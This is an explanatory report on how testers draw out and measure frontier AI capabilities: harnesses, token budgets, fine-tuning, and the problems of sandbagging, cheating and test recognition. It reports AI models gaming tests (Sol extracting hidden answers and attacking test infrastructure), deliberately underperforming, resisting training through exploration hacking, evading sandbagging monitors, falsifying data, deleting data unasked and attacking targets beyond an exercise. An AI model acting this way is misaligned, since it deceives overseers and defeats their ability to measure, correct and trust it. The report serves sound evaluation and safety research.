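OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the effect in July, using Sol. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support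 its explanation.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a still larger gain, from 30.16% to 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its harness. Strands Agents built the harness and reported that figure itself, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's own runs.

A more elaborate harness doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding harnesses with METR's default ones, the simplest of which only lets the model act, see the result and act again. Neither commercial harness outperformed the defaults with the models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The two findings are consistent if a harness matters most when it takes away something the model needs, such as its memory, and much less once the model has the basics.

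Earlier models depended more on the harness, the software around them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Others built CodeR after OpenAI had released GPT-4, so a test at release with the early harness would have measured less than a tenth of the ability the model later showed on those problems. By July 2025, SWE-bench reported a score of 65% on the benchmark's Verified version with a harness of only 100 lines of code. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that the harness affected scores on that version as much as the model did.

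### Attempts and computing budget

Testers usually stop a model when it has used a set number of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with the security company Irregular to study how raising that limit affects hacking ability. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that on about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

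AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The token budget doubles a little over four and a half times between those two figures, so the success rate rises by an average of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would report that the model nearly always fails.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a research briefing from mid-2026, reports the effect of a larger token budget as a change in time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

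When the token budget is low, models fail the longest tasks first. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens a model needed grew with the time a human would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The Last Ones, the simulated network intrusion described earlier, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

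A low token cap can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of a large budget. For models from the past year, AISI estimated that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Testers still have reasons to use a cap. Testing at large budgets is expensive, and AISI found that without its 2.5-million-token limit, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. But a cap chosen to make models comparable gives a poor estimate of what an attacker could do. At AISI's higher limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. If one run in 20 succeeds and each costs $10, an attacker pays an average of $200 per success, which a petty criminal could afford. Irregular recommends calculating this cost per success at several budgets. It tends to fall at first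 as the budget grows, then rise as more of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong.

More compute helps much less on some tasks. AISI found that every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a benchmark of health-related tasks, and thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on a set of hacking exercises rose with spending, but on a defensive benchmark the most expensive runs were not necessarily the best. The extra money often went on searches made after the agent had missed the key evidence. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found a similar limit in agents that train other AI models. On harder tasks, these agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and did not find a better one.

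A tester can also spend the budget on fresh attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a small example of this effect. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, but eight in total, because some of the problems it solved in the second run were different.

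*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares making fresh attempts with letting one run continue. It uses Elo ratings, the scale for ranking chess players, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Fresh attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget, because the best of ten attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating an eleventh. At small budgets, some agents gained more than that from longer runs, in which they could build on their earlier work. In the pooled results, every agent was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase by the largest budgets, which went up to 100 million tokens. A tester with budget left at that point may do better to start again than to let the same run continue.

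#### FrontierMath Erdős

Budgets and repeated attempts both affected a recent test on unsolved mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. It gets one attempt, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

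Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups, and Astra's total rose to five solved problems. It solved the original two, problems 74 and 126, every time it finished an attempt at them. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. Every solution to the last three cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384.

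A spending limit can be an arbitrary cut-off. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, explains in a footnote that OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged for its tokens at an older model's rates, about half the true cost. Astra therefore exceeded the intended $300 limit in the official run, disproving problem 1 for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the prices and removed that solution from the score. With a limit of $405, the same run would have scored 3.

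Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems without solving any. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the official run, so about eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. Because budgets and setups varied across the additional attempts, Epoch AI doesn't count them as a benchmark score, and the results can't show how much each change contributed.

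Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs from OpenAI. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't show that Astra could have solved 17. It is still a reason not to treat failure under one budget as a sign that a problem is beyond AI.

### Further training

Fine-tuning is a further round of training, usually on examples of a particular kind of task. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computing as the original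 training.

Most of the improvements in the survey, including changes to prompts and harnesses, had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The survey cites an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Many groups that could never build such a model could therefore afford to improve one.

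These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, ran no experiments, and do not have high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains are also narrow. Training a model on human examples and preferences, the method behind InstructGPT, produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests. But a narrow gain still matters to a tester if it is on the dangerous task they are worried about.

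Testers can also fine-tune a model themselves, training it on some examples of a dangerous task and testing it on others. Redwood Research expects this to work less well when the training examples come from people, because a model's best method may differ from a human's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to copy those people might perform worse than one using its own methods. Testers can avoid this problem by rewarding success instead, but only if the graders can recognise a good result.

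### Removing refusals

A model can refuse tasks it is able to complete, so a test that counts refusals as failures will underestimate its ability. For example, if a model could complete half of a set of hacking tasks but refuses 40% of them, regardless of difficulty, it will score 30% instead of 50%.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to separate refusals from real inability. Leaving refused tasks out of the score works only if the model refuses at random. If it mostly refuses the more harmful requests, the remaining tasks are the ones that matter least. Testing a helpful-only model is better, and Redwood Research notes that a developer can use the same one for many tests.

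Even a helpful-only model may perform below its best. Redwood Research suggests that some aversion to harmful tasks could survive helpful-only training, and that including a few dangerous tasks in that training would probably remove it. A model might also underperform because it imitates what a typical person would write. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to rule out.

After release, customers can try to get past refusals with carefully chosen prompts, and the developer can respond by adding filters or closing accounts. It can't do this to people who have the weights and train the refusals away.

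### What people could extract, and what the model might do unprompted

Testers use the same techniques to assess both dangers described earlier, that a person will get the model to cause harm and that the model will cause harm unprompted. Redwood Research calls these human-bounding and generalisation-bounding elicitation. In both, testers replace something they can't trust with a substitute that is at least as dangerous.

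For the first job, the substitute is a team that uses the model to carry out attacks, as a malicious customer would. The team should use the best prompts and harnesses it can find, and its budget should be at least as large as such a customer could afford.

For the second, testers substitute a version of the model that behaves as badly as the released one plausibly might. Suppose a company wants to use a model to write its software but worries that the model might insert backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that let an intruder in. Testers can instruct the model to insert them and count how many get past the company's monitoring. Nobody would give that instruction in normal use, but the test estimates how much damage the model could do if some unforeseen input led it to try.

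The second job is easier in one respect, because the company decides which tools and how much computing its own model gets, and nobody else can improve the harness, except perhaps the model itself. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built a new set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols' movements. A company that lets a model run code should therefore test what the model can do with the tools it makes.

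### Users of published weights

A hundred skilled contractors may be able to stand in for the few criminals who would misuse a model, as Redwood Research argued. But they can't represent everyone who might use published weights, partly because there are far more of them. Suppose each group working on a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a method that unlocks some dangerous ability. If a hundred groups work independently, there is about a 10% chance that at least one finds it. With ten thousand groups, at least one almost certainly will. The first group to find the method can publish it, and it then spreads to people who could never have found it themselves.

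Users also have more time than the developer's team, which works for weeks or months before release with the techniques available then. Users can apply techniques invented later. GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite improved in this way, and OpenAI concluded that evaluators should repeat their tests as outside harnesses improve. However, a developer can't recall weights that are already public, whatever a repeat test finds.

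Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which a developer applies its safeguards at a level of ability below the one it considers dangerous. The buffer has to cover all the improvements people might make to the model while it remains in use. That period can be as short as the time until the next test for a hosted model, but it has no end for published weights, so their buffer would have to be much larger, and nobody can say with confidence how large.

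### The case that the gap has narrowed

Some AI safety researchers think that the elicitation gap has shrunk since GPT-4, or at least hasn't grown. Developers now train models with reinforcement learning on many tasks that software can grade, such as programming and mathematics problems. This training rewards whatever methods succeed, so it already produces much of the improvement that once required clever prompts and harnesses. On this view, a tester who gives the model a similar budget on similar tasks will find little that the developer has missed.

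METR's comparison of coding harnesses supports this view, as does a result Adamczewski and Bloom cite from another mathematics benchmark, OEIS Open. On that benchmark, neither a more elaborate agent nor a library of mathematics papers improved on a basic agent with minimal tools. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and the standard harness removed it. A tester who used the settings the model was trained with would have avoided most of that gap.

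The view that the gap is small is much less convincing for budgets. AISI's sevenfold increase in time horizon came from spending more on the same models, and most of its runs cost less than a restaurant meal. Supporters of the view tend to set such gains aside as too expensive to be practical. They may be right about routine commercial work, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once can justify spending far more.

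There is also some evidence of unused ability in mathematics. After OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, people tried other models on the same problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, those models could already do more than anyone had got them to do, even without hints. But choosing problems that are known to be solvable is itself a considerable hint, so this is weaker evidence than success on problems chosen in advance.

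The view has the least support for tasks that are hard to grade. Reinforcement learning can't reliably reward good results if nobody can easily recognise them, which is often the case when a model advises a novice in a laboratory or runs a business for months. Developers also have little reason to train a model to help build weapons, so training may have left more of that ability for someone else to draw out. A plateau on HealthBench leaves the question open because it shows only that a larger budget stopped helping, and better prompts or further training might still have raised the score.

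A cautious developer could assume that a model would do as well on messy tasks as it does on similar ones that software can grade. If the model can complete 14-hour hacking tasks, for example, the developer would plan as though it could handle laboratory problems of the same length. This assumption will often overestimate the model's abilities, so the developer will have to restrict some harmless models. It could also underestimate them, because nobody has shown that a model can't be better at biology than it is at hacking.

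## When the tested model underperforms, cheats or recognises the test

Better prompts, tools and budgets reveal what a model can do only if it attempts the task as the testers intended. If it deliberately underperforms, its score will be too low. If it cheats, its score may be too high, and testers can't tell how it would have done honestly. If it recognises the test, it may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. These problems need different remedies. For example, further training can undo some deliberate underperformance, but it doesn't make a test look more like real work.

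### Password-locked models

To find out whether a method can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model that is hiding an ability they already know about. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They used the password to measure the models' true ability, then tried to recover that ability without it, as an outside tester would have to.

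The experiments covered programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice exam questions. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single correct answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred correct answers, perhaps because one letter gives a model much less information than a whole program does. When the researchers had locked several subjects, training on one usually unlocked the others, even if each had its own password.

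The method worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Answers from a mediocre model raised the locked model above the mediocre model's level, but often left it well short of its hidden ability, no matter how many answers the researchers used. This seriously limits the method for testing abilities that exceed any person's, because nobody can write the demonstrations.

Testers who can't write a good answer may still be able to recognise one, so Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successes. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that produced hardly any correct solutions to reward.

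Hofstätter and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities but activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, did not. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) offer an explanation in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They propose that a locked model's accuracy stays low until an internal signal comes close to the value it has when the model answers honestly. In eleven locked models, they set the signal directly to that value and recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance without further training.

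### AISI's auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models had hidden capabilities, but testers usually don't. AISI led a study of this situation, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on some tests and three were harmless, and a blue team had to work out which were which.

The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. It classified one of the five models correctly, where guessing would have got two or three right. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In a second phase, with up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

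Transcripts were a poor guide because the red team had trained the underperforming models to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. The red team had also given the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made harmless models look suspicious. The probes were more informative, but these habits also distorted their results.

In the second phase, training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model. It also improved some of the harmless models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider sandbagging easier to remove than to detect.

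To decide whether a model is too capable to release, a developer may only need to remove any sandbagging. It needs the higher score that results, and doesn't have to know why the first one was low. But a developer that can't detect sandbagging won't know whether to distrust the model's other results, including those on tasks for which the developer has no correct demonstration.

That is a large gap, because the demonstrations had to match the task. Training on tasks where the models weren't underperforming did not remove the sandbagging, and neither did training the models not to refuse. Testing a helpful-only model is therefore a good way to avoid refusals, but it gives little protection against this kind of sandbagging.

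### Models that avoid exploring

Reinforcement learning needs a model to succeed at least occasionally, which gives the model a way to resist it. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training compares their rewards. The training signal for attempt i is its advantage,

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r_i is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every attempt earns the same reward, the training sets the advantages to zero and there is nothing to reinforce. Suppose a model deliberately solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts, and the training compares eight at a time. About 92% of the groups will contain no success at all.

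Researchers had already suggested that a model might resist training in this way, and called it exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could do it. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, to underperform, then tried to restore its ability with reinforcement learning. On a programming benchmark, the version trained to underperform stayed well below normal for more than 500 training steps, while a version only instructed to underperform returned to normal within 100.

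How much reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy depended heavily on how the model underperformed. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, one version tried to pick any wrong answer, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another followed a fixed rule unrelated to the question, and its accuracy didn't change. Jang and colleagues think a fixed rule makes the attempts so alike that reinforcement learning has little to compare. They also found that it was harder for a model to resist the training on programming tasks with several checks each, because different attempts pass different checks. Testers who plan to use reinforcement learning therefore have a reason to choose tasks that award partial credit.

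In a more realistic experiment, the model underperformed only on questions tagged as an evaluation. Reinforcement learning rewarded accuracy on both tagged and untagged questions, but it improved the model's answers to the untagged ones and made its answers to the tagged ones worse. A tester who saw the improvement on untagged questions could easily conclude that the training had worked.

Fine-tuning on correct examples solved the problem here too. Ten steps raised accuracy on the tagged biology questions from 80% to 98%. About 100 steps were enough in programming, where the examples came from a smaller model and were filtered to keep the good ones. These results are more encouraging than those Greenblatt and colleagues got with mediocre demonstrations, but the filtering requires a tester who can tell which answers are good.

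### Planted and natural underperformance

In all these experiments, researchers caused the underperformance. A model that began to sandbag on its own might be harder to deal with. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password is a simple rule, while a natural tendency might depend on the situation in complicated ways. The locking also trained their models to do the task well whenever the password was present, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment with toy models, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

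Underperformance in real cases could also be easier to deal with than in the auditing game. A model that decides to underperform may have to reason about when and how, and testers can often read that reasoning. The red team in the auditing game trained its models directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it. Taylor and colleagues accept that real cases could be easier or harder.

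Le and colleagues found that the signal of underperformance inside a model differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused it. A detector built from planted examples might therefore rely on the wrong signal when underperformance arises naturally.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, looked for a more general sign of sandbagging. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They gave four models the same questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly, and recorded which heads' activity rose and fell together. The connections within groups of heads weakened during sandbagging in all four models, under each of four methods of forming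 the groups. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered some of the hidden performance and lowered accuracy under the instructions to answer correctly by at most 1.25 percentage points.

A pattern that appears in four models is more promising than a signal tied to one kind of lock. But the researchers had asked for both an honest run and a dishonest one, so they could compare the two. A tester who suspects a model of sandbagging has no run known to be honest to use for comparison.

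Testers can instead change what the model believes without training it to sandbag. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test of this kind on an open model, Kimi K2.6. Testers give the model harmless data-analysis questions and tell it that the questions stand in for a test of dangerous abilities, and that a high score would lead the developer to retrain it. They then fine-tune the model on invented documents that make this claim more believable. If its score falls once it believes the claim, that suggests a tendency to sandbag that nobody trained into it. Testers don't need to know the model's true ability, but they do have to rule out that the fine-tuning itself made the model worse. Even then, the result wouldn't show that the model had underperformed on any real test.

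### Cheating and METR's time horizon

Cheating caused trouble for one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of a large set of software tasks, runs the model on them, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the human task length at which the curve gives the model an even chance of success. The curve can be written as

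p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person would need, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 11.3 hours and β is 1, the model completes about 92% of one-hour tasks and 22% of 40-hour tasks. The model itself may take far less time than a person.

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

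The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

At 40 hours a week, the estimates range from less than two working days to nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years.

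Suppose a suite has ten very long tasks, and a model solves two legitimately, fails two and cheats on the other six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, so the estimated horizon changes a lot depending on how the tester counts cheating.

None of the three methods gives a fair estimate of what Sol could do honestly. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task, when it may have found a shortcut first. Counting it as a success credits Sol with software skills it didn't use. Discarding the run follows Harding and Sharadin's rule that a tester should score only real attempts at the task, and seems best in principle. But if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes many that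 would probably have failed, and makes the estimate too high. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test did little to establish it. METR based it on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

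The terms of the evaluation are a further reason for caution. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review, but it warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

Cheating is easier to correct than sandbagging, because testers who find an exploit can fix the environment and run the task again. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. Until testers rerun the affected tasks, a developer deciding whether to release the model should treat those results as missing, because using the 11.3-hour figure alone would count every shortcut as evidence of weakness.

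A shortcut can also be evidence of a dangerous skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model faces extremely hard hacking problems but could attack a separate part of the test infrastructure, which it has no permission to touch. Sol, the older model, mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. These attacks took about as much hacking skill as some of the benchmark's easier problems, so a tester who recorded them only as failures would lose evidence of that skill. Astra never attacked the infrastructure and solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

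### Recognising a test

Astra's clean record in that test is less reassuring than it looks, because the model often reasoned about how the test worked, especially whether the problem was meant to be impossible. A model that suspects a test is meant to catch it misbehaving may behave well only for that reason.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is mainly a problem for tests of propensity, because a model that notices the test may behave better than usual. In a capability test, awareness is often harmless, and the tester can even tell the model that it is being tested and ask for its best work. Awareness lowers a capability score only if the model is also inclined to underperform and does so. It does make selective sandbagging possible, though, because a model can't underperform only in tests unless it can recognise them.

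Suppose a model would misbehave in a fraction r of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test, which it does in a fraction a of test runs. The rate that testers observe is then

(1 − a) × r.

The true rate is twice the observed one if the model recognises half of the tests, and a hundred times the observed one if it recognises 99% of them.

#### Measurements on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol each continue from the same point. In 9.6% of Astra's runs, its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 2.8% of Sol's. Several different models had done the original work, and their rate was 0.76%, so models occasionally mention a possible evaluation even during real work.

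Astra took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of the replayed tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had expressed suspicion that it was being tested, the reduction was about 57%, so visible awareness of testing doesn't explain the improvement.

Apollo Research found much higher awareness in its tests, which were built to tempt a model into deception or sabotage. At maximum effort, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. If half of the runs were uninformative, the formula above gives a true rate of about 0.34%, still roughly a hundred times lower than Sol's. But the 50.6% covers all of Apollo's tests, and awareness may have been higher in this task. Astra may also have recognised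 tests without writing it down. Apollo, which had three days for its testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

OpenAI also measures verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. When the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. The company suggests treating a test with a lot of metagaming like one that the model saw during training. All these measures rely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol. If a future model's reasoning showed less awareness of being tested, the change would therefore be hard to interpret.

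Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, the results overstate the danger. AISI isn't fully reassured, because models from other companies have wrongly decided that part of their environment was simulated and then taken unauthorised actions against real systems.

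#### Detection and behaviour in open models

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied both recognition and behaviour change in open-weight models. They first asked 37 models to sort conversations into tests and real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Twenty-four models beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, below the human baseline of 0.819.

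Some of that success came from recognising the format of tests, which often have numbered options and formal wording. When the researchers used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622 and some of the stronger models did no better than guessing.

They then changed how they introduced harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. The average compliance rate was 18.0% for the original requests. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, as expected if models behave better when observed. But it fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real. Both cues seem to have made the models more careful, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that models behave well only when tested.

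Only one of the 15 correlations between the different measures of awareness was statistically significant, so a model's ability to detect tests is a poor guide to its results on most of the other measures. The exception was a strong negative correlation (−0.79) between detection and resistance to framing. Models that were better at spotting tests tended to change their safety behaviour more when the wording changed. Most of the models were small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to a model like Astra.

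### The case against alarm

So far there is little evidence that leading models deliberately underperform on dangerous-capability tests without being told to. METR judged in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing so. Astra scored highly enough on hacking tests for OpenAI to place it at the Critical level, which none of the company's earlier models had reached, so any underperformance on those tests wasn't enough to avoid the strictest safeguards. This is weaker evidence about tests of biology or AI research, where a model could still hold back.

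Jang and colleagues tested whether leading models would underperform if told that they were in training and that showing dangerous abilities would lead to shutdown or retraining. Some models did underperform when given full information and a suggested strategy, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points. When told only that they were in training, most models answered honestly or withheld information they considered harmful. The researchers conclude that current models can reason about resisting training but don't do so spontaneously.

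One of their own results suggests that conclusion is a little too strong. When 12 models had to discover the facts by reading files, an AI judge classified 17.9% of the responses as exploration hacking, even with the least information. That rate is too high to call the behaviour absent, but it is far from proof of a general tendency, because the files still described the training and many models reasoned about the situation without acting on it.

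METR is somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents of Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported them to METR. METR infers that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. But METR says it could become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra shows less bad behaviour than Sol on most of OpenAI's tests, but those tests can't show whether Astra is better behaved or harder to catch.

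The reassurance also depends on being able to read a model's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that a poor result alone often can't show whether the model failed or held back, and that the written reasoning helps to tell the two apart. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model appeared able to do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging. Because Astra was following instructions, this doesn't show that it sandbags by choice, but it makes a clean report from those monitors weaker evidence that a model was trying its best.

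## Why a new kind of system is hard to characterise

Even a model that performs as well as it can on every test can be hard to characterise, because people designed the tests before anyone knew what the model could do. They had to guess which harms to test for, how hard to make the tasks, and whether success on one task would imply success on another. In 2026 several of those guesses proved wrong, including AISI's forecast about its hardest hacking test.

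### Harms that nobody has listed

A tester can measure only the harms that someone has thought of. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI came to build its own cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. The institute had started with public Capture the Flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the player must find a hidden piece of text. These were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, so AISI designed ranges based on its risk models, its accounts of how AI could lead to a serious attack. That makes the ranges more relevant, but an attack missing from the risk models will also be missing from the ranges.

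Gaps in coverage lower a test's sensitivity just as weak elicitation does. In the earlier release example, with a 5% chance of danger, a pass justified release only if the tests caught at least about 51% of dangerous models. Suppose a developer's tests cover only 60% of the dangerous abilities a model might have, and catch 80% of those they cover. Their overall sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, which is too low. Even perfect elicitation on the same tests couldn't raise it above 60%. The coverage figure here is invented, because nobody can count the harms that developers haven't thought to test for.

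Developers can't complete the list by looking at what they trained a model to do. Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated network intrusion described earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly arises without explicit training, as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy.

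That explanation is plausible, since finding a flaw in a program in order to fix it is also much of the work of exploiting it. But AISI tests models from outside and is describing an industry-wide trend. Two companies' models would also have reached a similar level if both companies had trained them on hacking tasks.

Testers noticed these abilities because they were already testing for hacking. If AISI is right that the abilities were by-products of general improvements, the same improvements could also produce a dangerous ability that no test covers. Testers can partly address this by treating a large gain in a general skill as a reason to look for new harms. For example, if a model can suddenly work alone on software for days, they should ask what else somebody could do with that skill, whether or not the developer trained the model for it.

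Adding a harm to the list doesn't immediately produce a test for it. In February 2025 Ghanem was already criticising hacking puzzles for representing defensive monitoring poorly. Fourteen months later, AISI's ranges still had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

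### Tests that are too easy

METR could say only that Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, because just 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's test set would take a skilled person that long.

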